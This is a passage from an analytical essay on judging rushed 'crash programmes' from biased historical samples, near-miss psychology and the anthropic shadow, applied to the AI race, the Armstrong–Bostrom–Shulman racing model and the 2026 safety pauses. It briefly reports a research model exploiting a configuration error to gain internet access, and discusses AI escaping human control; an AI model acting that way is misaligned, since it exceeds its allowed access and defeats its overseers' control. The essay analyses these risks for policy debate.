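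This selection matters most when people use the list to explain success. D'Souza and colleagues write that all the innovation missions were tightly integrated, heavily incentivised and given high priority, and that such conditions allow people to build new systems quickly. That may be true, but the list cannot establish it. If failed programmes had the same features just as often, the features would not explain why these missions succeeded.

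### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The table omits the American attempt to build a nuclear-powered bomber, which began in 1946. An aircraft with a reactor could in theory have stayed in the air for days without refuelling. The main difficulty was weight, because the crew needed heavy shielding from the radiation.

Engineers ran jet engines on nuclear heat at a test site in Idaho, and a modified B-36 bomber made 47 flights carrying a small working reactor that did not power the plane. Supporters pressed for an early flight, partly to beat the Soviet Union. In December 1958 the magazine Aviation Week falsely reported that the Soviets were already testing a nuclear-powered bomber. President Kennedy cancelled the American programme in March 1961, after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, before any nuclear-powered aircraft had flown.

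That sum is roughly $10 billion in 2023 dollars, about the same as the table's figure for GPS and more than the $7 billion for the Human Genome Project. The aircraft also had a tangible goal. It might have failed the deadline test, since the target date for the first flight kept moving, but a study of crash programmes needs to include those that miss their deadlines and then disappear.

The programme's history also gives some support to D'Souza and colleagues' argument that missions need a clear objective and a committed sponsor, because its goals and budget changed repeatedly. But it is only one more case, and a historian would need many such failures to tell whether the programmes failed because they were poorly organised or because they were trying to build something impractical.

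### Learning from very few cases

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), the organisation theorists James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz asked how organisations can learn when they have experienced hardly any of the events that matter. They suggested treating what happened as one draw from many possible histories, and using near misses and imagined alternatives to learn about the others. For example, an airline with almost no fatal crashes can study near collisions.

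A near miss is an event that luck or a last defence kept from becoming a disaster. Near misses can improve an estimate of p, the chance of an accident, but only if somebody knows how reliable the last defence was. Suppose a programme runs 20 tests without an accident. With 95 percent confidence, the risk per test could still be as high as 14 percent. Now suppose that something went wrong in five of those tests and only a safety valve prevented an accident each time. If engineers know that the valve fails one time in ten, they can estimate the risk at 0.25 × 0.1, or 2.5 percent per test. If the valve fails half the time, the estimate is 12.5 percent.

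March and colleagues pointed out that people can interpret a near miss in opposite ways. When a pilot avoids a collision, the airline can conclude that flying is dangerous because the aircraft came so close, or safe because the pilot avoided the other aircraft.

### Experiments on near misses

People often find near misses reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional project manager. He was short of time before launching an uncrewed spacecraft, so he skipped a review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and others that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the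 failure.

In another experiment, students operated a simulated rover that could suffer wheel damage. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose riskier options.

This could be reasonable if the risk were unknown, because surviving several dangerous episodes is some evidence that they were less dangerous than they seemed. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation but concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

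They and Matthew Cronin later tested the effect with hurricanes. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes an experiment in which about 100 people, including business students, decided whether to buy flood insurance for a new house. One group heard nothing about near misses, a second heard of one near miss the previous year, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. According to Newswise, people with near-miss experience bought less insurance, and some bought none. In a second study, people with near-miss experience were also less willing to evacuate. If the three insurance groups were the same size, each had about 33 people, enough to detect a large effect reliably but not a small one.

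How people describe a near miss can reverse its effect on risk-taking. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used stories about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk when they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held across different levels of expertise.

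Researchers disagree somewhat about why people make riskier choices after a near miss. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that a near miss without visible damage made people more optimistic but did not change their general willingness to take risks. In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, Kirshner (2021) ran four more studies and attributed the riskier choices to base-rate neglect, or paying too little attention to how often something generally happens.

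Evidence from real storms is less clear. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, which found that the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor influence on people's decisions about whether to leave for Hurricane Fran later that year. Deciding whether to leave home is different from choosing an option in a story, so near misses may affect behaviour less in real storms than in the experiments.

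A historian who sorts past programmes into successes and failures will probably make the mistake of counting near misses as successes, as NASA did with shuttle flights that returned with damaged O-rings before the Challenger disaster.

People can also read too much into near misses. Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. But near misses, like warnings, are easier to notice after a disaster. Suppose near misses preceded 90 percent of disasters but also occurred in 60 percent of programmes that never had a disaster. Learning of a near miss would then raise the odds of disaster by only half.

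### The anthropic shadow

A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who rely on past frequencies therefore underestimate such dangers. Their examples are natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

Suppose there is a chance P of a huge eruption in each period, and a chance Q that life survives if one happens. The chance that survivors find an eruption in any given period of their past is

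PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

The top of the fraction is the chance that an eruption happens and life survives it, and the bottom is the chance that life survives the period, with or without an eruption. Suppose P, the chance of an eruption, is 50 percent and Q, the chance that life survives one, is 10 percent, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. In one period, 500 have no eruption and 500 have one, and life survives on 50 of those 500. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or 9.1 percent, have had an eruption, while the true chance of an eruption, 50 percent, is 5.5 times as high.

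If humanity could not survive an eruption, people alive today would never find one in their past, however common eruptions are. For events that would certainly end humanity, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument ignores survival itself as evidence. If eruptions were common and usually fatal, life would probably have ended long ago, so its long history is evidence that they are rare.

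To compare the two effects, suppose life has survived 11 periods with one eruption and Q is still 10 percent. The question is whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50 percent or 9.1 percent, the frequency in the record.

| Evidence | Its probability if P is 50% | Its probability if P is 9.1% | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | The lower risk, by 281 to 1 |
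| Exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | The higher risk, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | The lower risk, by 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors should expect to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would normally produce, which is why the second row favours the higher risk. But survival is much stronger evidence for the lower risk. Thomas argues that when the record is long enough, the two effects cancel out and the observed frequency is a good estimate of the true one.

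Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the same volcanic record. The Martian would exist whatever happened on Earth, so in principle no eruption is hidden from her. But she and her counterpart on Earth have the same evidence about volcanoes, and he sees no reason for them to reach different conclusions.

Part of this argument is controversial. Philosophers disagree about whether simply being a particular person should change someone's estimate of how many people exist. Changing that estimate could also change the estimated risk of extinction. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on settling this dispute, but he expects others to object.

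His main point seems right. Someone who has crossed a field a hundred times without injury has good reason to doubt that it is full of mines, even though they could not have concluded the opposite if a mine had killed them. The absence of a catastrophe is evidence, but its strength depends on the length of the record. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons for about 77 years without a nuclear war. At 95 percent confidence, that record is consistent with an annual risk as high as about 4 percent. The anthropic shadow would not change this estimate much, since a nuclear war would probably have left survivors to record it.

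### What a sounder sample would need

Thomas gives an example that also applies to crash programmes. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are weak evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose them for being old. If the researcher instead picks ten young people at random and all of them reach 100, the result is impressive.

A fair study of rushed programmes would likewise list them by how they began. A historian could start with records made before anyone knew the results, such as budget requests, contracts or orders to hurry. During the Second World War, for example, the American Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,000 research contracts. Fifty drawn at random would include many forgotten projects, and the historian could then check which of the fifty took extra risks to save time.

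Medicine already has lists of this kind, because databases record many clinical trials when they begin. D'Souza and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 7 percent of vaccine candidates sponsored outside industry that enter development are licensed. Regulators cleared four of Warp Speed's six candidates, but the programme chose promising candidates, many of them from large companies, so the difference in success rates does not measure the effect of its methods.

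The historian would also need careful programmes for comparison. A 30 percent success rate for rushed programmes is poor if careful ones succeed 60 percent of the time, but good if they succeed 10 percent of the time. The historian should define haste, success and disaster before looking at the results, and follow every programme for the same length of time. Five years of follow-up would have been too short to discover that DDT thinned birds' eggshells.

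A fair sample of 50 rushed programmes would be enough to correct a large error in the estimated success rate. If 15 of them succeeded, the true rate would probably be between about 17 and 43 percent, well below the remembered rate of 60 percent.

The effect of haste on disasters is harder to measure because disasters are rarer. If haste doubled the risk of disaster from 5 to 10 percent, a study would need more than 400 rushed programmes and as many careful ones to have a good chance of detecting the difference. There have probably never been that many comparable crash programmes.

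## What these cases can say about racing in AI

Most people who argue about AI cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, rather than a fair sample of crash programmes. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can (quoted by Mateusz in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis). In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a government platform for using AI in science, with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, according to the legal news outlet CAFE.

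Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has openly accepted trading safety for speed. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

Critics use the same history. CAFE objects that the Manhattan Project was a secret weapons programme during a declared war, whereas Congress openly authorised peacetime projects such as Apollo. Martin and Halina pointed out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that physicists understood fission before the project began and could tell at once whether a bomb worked, while nobody agreed on how to recognise general intelligence in a machine. They also doubted that any AI project would attract as much money as the Manhattan Project, about $30 billion in today's terms,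 but companies have since spent far more on AI.

Martin and Halina add that people who invoke a famous project use its success to make their own proposals look promising. The American project to build a nuclear-powered aircraft also had government money and a feared Soviet rival, but it failed, and nobody proposes to copy it.

The racing argument holds that a country or company should build advanced AI as fast as it can, accepting added risk, because a rival would otherwise get there first. It needs four premises:

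1. A rival is really racing.
2. Arriving first brings a decisive benefit.
3. Safety work costs time that matters.
4. The added harm is bearable.

If the third were false, for example, a country could race without taking any added risk.

### Is the rival really racing?

German chemists discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Germany would use fission to build a bomb. He helped write a warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, and soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia.

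By 1942 the German project was no longer a serious attempt to build a bomb. The army had decided early that year that a bomb would come too late for the war. In June, Heisenberg and his colleagues briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who concluded that a bomb would take at least three or four years. Small groups went on working, mainly on an experimental reactor that never sustained a chain reaction. The Americans achieved one in Chicago in December 1942 and were soon building factories to make bomb material.

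The Allies learned this slowly. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was only small-scale research, but the Americans were not convinced. In November 1944 the American scientific mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had done. Allied troops captured the last German reactor experiment in April 1945, three months before the first American bomb test.

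The decision to race Germany to an atomic bomb was sound, given what was known in 1942. But as in the swine flu campaign of 1976, nobody set a point at which to reconsider. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up, but nearly everyone else stayed. Hanford released its half a million curies of radioactive iodine in 1945, after the discovery in Strasbourg. Shortening the fuel's cooling time therefore did nothing to beat a German bomb, though it may have brought forward the bombs dropped on Japan.

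Einstein later called signing the letter a great mistake. Without the fear of Germany, the United States might have spent less on the project than the 0.4 percent of GDP it spent in the peak year, and nuclear weapons might not have arrived until after the war, or even until after Stalin's death in 1953. This is speculative, because British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practicable.

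American officials made a similar mistake about missiles. In the late 1950s the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by about 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, worked 70-hour weeks because he believed the country was in desperate danger. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about 40 American missiles. Ellsberg wrote in his memoir, The Doomsday Machine, that the fear had been an illusion.

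Intelligence can also underestimate a rival. The first Soviet bomb came four years earlier than American analysts expected. These are all famous cases, so counting them would not tell us how often a feared rival turns out to be racing.

Advocates of racing in AI have better evidence than Szilárd had, because Chinese companies publish their models and anyone can test them. Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic has also accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities, according to Arbel and Tokson.

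That shows China is capable of racing, but Germany had capable physicists too, and its government never decided to build the bomb. Mateusz judged in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one priority among many and cared more about particular applications than about general intelligence. He also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who found that the US-China Commission had offered no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking general intelligence to gain a decisive advantage. Both judgments are old for such a fast-moving field, and a government can change its mind quickly or in secret.

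If the United States races to develop AI, China could decide to start racing too. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb only after Hiroshima, and Mateusz warns that the Commission's proposal could start the race it was meant to win.

*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes testing the premise. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research and development, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if China seems determined to race regardless. If China was racing, the United States would have lost part of its lead finding out. The German case suggests that ways of finding out that sacrifice less of the lead, such as better intelligence, would also be very valuable.

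### What would the winner gain?

In 2014 Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Advocates of racing usually use milder terms, such as Amodei's "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. They have in mind a more lasting advantage than any in the historical cases.

The nearest precedent, the American monopoly on atomic bombs, lasted only four years and gave the United States little control over what Stalin did. Radar and the COVID-19 vaccines were decisive because the deadline came from an enemy air force or a virus. In a race with a rival, the deadline depends on how fast the rival is moving, so the first premise matters here too.

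Arbel and Tokson argue that competition in AI has no finish line and that leads are soon lost. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems step by step before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar abilities. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips. They argue that those leads lasted because they depended on factories, capital and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy, whereas ideas in AI spread through papers and people changing jobs.

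The best argument that a lead in AI could last is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then develop still better ones. If each improvement speeds up the next, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. Bombs and submarines could not design their successors, so the past cases are weak evidence against this possibility.

In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson wrote that they expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit the process. Events since then have strengthened the opposing view. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of AI companies, warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer.

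Even a very large lead might not be enough. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. China also has nuclear weapons, and Arbel and Tokson note that many of them are not connected to networks an AI could attack.

The Manhattan Trap, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman that Mateusz summarises, argues that the assumptions used to justify racing are also reasons not to race. Suppose that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A government about to lose the race would then have a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. Both sides would also have a reason to neglect safety, which makes it more likely that neither could control what it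 builds. Even if one side won safely, a few people could end up with immense power.

States have occasionally attacked a rival's nuclear programme, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But nobody attacked the American or Soviet programmes, so a race in AI would not be certain to provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman's argument shows that if advocates of racing claim a greater prize for winning, they must also accept that the race is more dangerous, because a greater prize gives the rival more reason to take desperate risks. It doesn't show that a country would be better off letting its rival win.

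### A model of cutting corners

Racing to the Precipice, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of this problem. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so a team can move ahead by taking less care. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

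A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − d. Its expected payoff from winning is then just under s − d, and its payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e). It will therefore overtake whenever s − d is greater than s(1 − e), so the most care the leader can take without giving its rival a reason to overtake is

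s = d ÷ e

or full safety, if d is at least as large as e. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

| Leader's advantage, d | Chance of disaster if e = 0.2 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

A close race between enemies is therefore very dangerous, even though both teams would prefer to avoid a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information tends to make the race more dangerous. In one example, two teams have total enmity, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both know everything, it averages 67 percent, because teams that discover they are close cut their safety much further. But a leading team that learns its advantage is greater than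 0.5 can be more careful than it would have been without that knowledge. The Manhattan Project's leaders had roughly this kind of advantage but didn't know it.

The second and third premises are built into the model, where only the first finisher wins and more safety always means less speed. In practice, neither is always true. The crew of Nautilus trained while their submarine was still being built, which made it safer without delaying it. When a safety measure takes no extra time, a team in a close race has no reason to skip it.

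### How much time did the pauses of 2026 cost?

In 2026 two leading AI companies stopped or postponed some of their most advanced work for safety reasons. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October.

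This was a stand-down, like those after the spaceflight accidents but much shorter. A one-day precaution against an 11-day stand-down saves time on average only if it lowers the chance of such an incident by more than about 9 percentage points. A company that cared only about its schedule would therefore skip many sensible precautions, as the Soviet missile programme did before the Nedelin explosion. A serious AI accident could bring a much longer stoppage, perhaps imposed by a government, and precautions would then save more time.

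On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. The delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

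Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic's lead over Chinese companies is 6 to 12 months, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of it. But Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. That is much less than six weeks because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Similarly, a month lost on Apollo's command module barely delayed the Moon landing while the lunar module was running even later.

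Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated these waits with the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland's estimates also rely on.

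| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
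| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The 37- and 126-day figures come from Gould and Bostock, and the others from Lifland. A wait delays progress more than the single postponement because it is repeated for each new model. But researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, which limits the effect.

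All these figures depend on one model of a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish, and Lifland gives wide ranges around his medians. He also favours a much longer pause, so he might be inclined to find that short ones achieve little. Still, if his first estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic gained at least six weeks to secure its next model and lost a few days of progress. Three days would be about 3 percent of a three-month lead. The third premise therefore looks weak for precautions like this one.

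Other precautions might take much longer. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead, so he wants an agreement with China. The third premise is a much stronger argument against safety work on that scale, and a country that did the work alone would probably lose its lead. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the waits themselves would add up to only 84 days.

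### Amodei's case and Sacks's objection

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts part of the racing argument. He writes that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he argues that the risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, examine it and hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore wants to keep the lead and use some of it for safety.

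In the Precipice model, that is what a leader with a comfortable advantage should do. But a leading AI company is often only a few months or less ahead of its American competitors. Amodei proposes binding all of them by law. His outline includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block dangerous training or releases.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls this "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to shut out smaller ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning that the rules would impose fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb, but that would ruin businesses making many small custom models. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin,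 2026) reports that in September Sacks had argued that the companies were free to slow down by themselves, and that product liability should discipline them instead of an approval system. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules it proposes. But Amodei's waiting period applies only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so a well-drafted law could exempt most small custom models. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down a little without being forced to. Slowing down a lot is much harder, and in their statement the employees blame competition between companies and between countries. Liability can deter accidents when victims can sue and the company can pay them, but it offers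 little protection against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

### When the loss may be permanent

All the historical programmes caused losses that their countries survived, so other people could learn from an accident and try again. An AI that escaped human control might leave nobody able to do so.

Whether a failure is recoverable matters most when risks repeat. Suppose a government takes 100 gambles, each with a 1 percent chance of failure. If each failure sets it back a year, it should expect to lose about one year in total. If a single failure ends everything, it has a 37 percent chance of surviving all 100. Most people who ran hurried programmes in the past could reasonably judge them by their average results, but averages are a poor guide when one failure can rule out any further attempts.

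More historical cases would not solve this problem. Humanity's survival is evidence that past dangers from bombs, rockets and chemicals were not extreme, even allowing for the anthropic shadow (we could not observe a past in which humanity died out). But it cannot show how likely people are to lose control of a machine more capable than they are.

The Manhattan Project did face one possible loss of this kind. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found errors in the reasoning, and later calculations showed that such a fire would lose energy faster than it produced it. The physicists could work this out before the first test because they understood the reactions involved. Nobody can yet make an equivalent calculation for a superintelligent AI. One of the main disagreements between Amodei and Lifland is about how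 long it would take to find one, if one exists.

Advocates of speed can reply that delay may also cause permanent losses. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so every month of delay would lead to preventable deaths. This is a real harm, like the deaths that an earlier COVID-19 vaccine would have prevented. It is also why Bostrom's model of when to launch can favour accepting a high risk.

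A rival's victory might be permanent too. Dictatorships have so far ended through defeat, revolt or divisions among their rulers, but one that controlled advanced AI could watch everybody and might not need the loyalty of soldiers or officials. In January Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", and he considered China the country most likely to overtake the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If both outcomes would be permanent, permanence alone does not settle which risk to take.

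A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this argument with numbers. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if a careful company builds AI quickly and 60 percent if someone else does. If only the careful company stops, the world is worse off.

The same reasoning can support slowing down if others might follow. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 90 percent if everybody slows down, 80 percent if a company races, and 60 percent if it stops alone. Stopping first is then better than racing if there is more than a two-thirds chance that the others will stop too. Small precautions are easier to justify, since a company that gives up two or three days runs very little risk of being overtaken.

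The chance that others would follow is uncertain, but it can change. In September 2026 the leading American companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and the American government took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's leaders also called for shared limits on how capable AI may become. None of this yet requires any company or country to slow down.
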